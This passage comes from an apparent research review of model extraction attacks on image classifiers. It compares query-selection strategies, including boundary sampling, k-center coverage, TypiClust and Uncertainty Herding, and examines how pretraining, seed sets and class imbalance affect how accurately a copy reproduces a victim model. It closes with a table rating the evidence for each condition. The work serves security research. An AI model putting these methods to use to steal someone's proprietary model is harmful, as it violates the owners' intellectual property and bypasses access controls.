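| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% | 17.5 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% | 4.6 |

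The number of classes doesn't fully explain these losses. The copies of the two victims with the most classes lost the most, but the CIFAR-10 copy lost far more than the traffic-sign copy, even though Atli and colleagues describe both losses as low or zero. The traffic-sign loss was also much smaller than the 14.2-point gap Pal and colleagues reported. Atli and colleagues used pretrained networks, which may have made hard labels sufficient for traffic signs.

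### The first substitute

Boundary sampling relies on the substitute's predictions, so a better first substitute should make it more effective. Yet Hacohen and colleagues found that even accurate uncertainty scores can be unhelpful at the start. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its margins to choose examples for a second network, which began with ten labels and received ten more each round. Choosing the examples with the smallest margins worked even worse than the usual uncertainty methods. Hacohen and colleagues suggest the usual methods do better because their poor estimates make them behave more like random selection.

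This matters for extraction because the well-trained network is in a similar position to the victim. With very few queries, even an attacker who knew exactly where the victim's boundary was might do better to start with typical inputs, so a poor estimate of the boundary is only part of the problem.

The choice of seed set can also help. TypiClust still beat the other rules when Hacohen and colleagues gave it a random seed set, but it did better when it chose the seed itself, which it can do because its features come from the unlabelled pool. In extraction, Psathas got mixed results from a seed chosen with an untrained substitute, whose predictions contain much less useful information than pretrained features do.

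At small budgets, the combination helped Schmidl's weak substitutes much more than Oliynyk and colleagues' pretrained ones. A good initial substitute may guide the search better but leave less room for improvement.

### Pretrained features

Pretrained features can help coverage sampling from the first round, because they place similar images close together before the attacker has any labels. In one of Bae and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a pretrained network supplied fixed features and only a small classifier learned from the labels. At low budgets, MaxHerding, a coverage method, beat random selection by 10.6 points, and Uncertainty Herding, which adds uncertainty, beat it by 11.2. Adding uncertainty mattered more at high budgets, where MaxHerding fell 1.2 points below random selection but Uncertainty Herding stayed 2.0 points above it.

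When Bae and colleagues trained the whole pretrained network, the benefit of combining varied with the dataset and the budget. On CIFAR-100, Uncertainty Herding was about level with the coverage methods at low budgets and about 2% ahead at high ones. On DomainNet, which includes drawings and paintings as well as photographs, it beat MaxHerding by 1.5% to 2% even at low budgets.

In model extraction, pretraining often raises the score of every query-selection rule. Atli and colleagues used a pretrained model to copy a pretrained CIFAR-10 victim, and the copy reached 88.2% accuracy, or 93% of the victim's accuracy. When the victim was a smaller network trained from scratch, the copy reached 61.4%, or 73% of the victim's accuracy. For traffic signs, the copy's accuracy fell from 97% of the victim's to 59%. The victims differed in design as well as pretraining, so either difference could explain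 these drops.

The choice of queries may matter less when most of the substitute's accuracy comes from pretraining. Marich's lead on CIFAR-10 nearly disappeared when the substitute was pretrained. But Jindal and colleagues also used pretrained networks, and adding k-center still improved their results a lot on Caltech-256 and CUBS-200.

### The number and balance of classes

Jindal and colleagues' results didn't consistently show a larger gain from coverage on victim models with many classes, even though more classes mean more boundaries for a batch of uncertain inputs to miss. In ordinary active learning, Bae and colleagues' combination beat its better component by an average of 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, 1.3 on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes (averages calculated here across the three budget levels). The differences between datasets are too small to show that the number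 of classes matters.

The balance of queries across classes may matter as much as the number of queries. When Atli and colleagues sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to their CIFAR-10 victim model, it seldom returned "deer" or "horse". The copy was 84% accurate on deer and 79% on horses, compared with 95% and 96% for the victim. On cars, the copy was only 2 percentage points behind. Atli and colleagues suggest querying more images from the rare classes or dropping some low-confidence images from the training set. Dropping low-confidence images would conflict with boundary sampling, which selects inputs on which the models aren't confident.

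Synthetic queries can be even less balanced. When Pal and colleagues sent uniform noise to their victim models, the MNIST model classified most of it as "6" and the CIFAR-10 model classified most of it as "frog". An attacker could spread such queries evenly across the space of possible images and still get very few examples of the other classes.

In ordinary active learning, TypiClust's choices matched the true mix of classes more closely than those of the other rules, even though it chose without seeing the labels. On a version of CIFAR-10 with some classes much rarer than others, it still did best at low budgets and fell behind at high ones. Hacohen and colleagues' results suggest that clustering in good features can produce a balanced set of labels, but the victim's classes must form separate groups in the pool. No selection rule can find photographs resembling deer if the pool has none.

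### Evidence for each condition

| Condition | Expected effect on combining | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-sized budget | Largest lead over the better single rule | Moderate in active learning; no clear trend in extraction |
| Balance shifts from coverage to uncertainty during the attack | Better results than a fixed combination | Moderate in active learning; untested in extraction |
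| Large batches | More benefit from adding coverage to a boundary rule | Weak; no extraction test compares the rules at different batch sizes |
| Wider filter | Behaviour closer to pure k-center | Follows from the method; the best width is unknown |
| Pool similar to the victim's data | More useful uncertainty scores, and results closer to ordinary active learning | Strong that the pool affects extraction; indirect for combining |
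| Soft labels | Unclear, since they could favour either component | Strong that they help extraction; none for combining |
| Better first substitute | More reliable boundary sampling, but less room for improvement | Mixed in extraction; active learning suggests that typical inputs are still better at very small budgets |
| Pretrained features | More useful coverage in early rounds | Moderate in active learning; mixed in extraction |
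| Many classes | More benefit from spreading queries across boundaries | Mixed in extraction; weak in active learning |
| Unbalanced answers from the victim | More benefit from coverage, if the pool contains the rare classes | Indirect in both |
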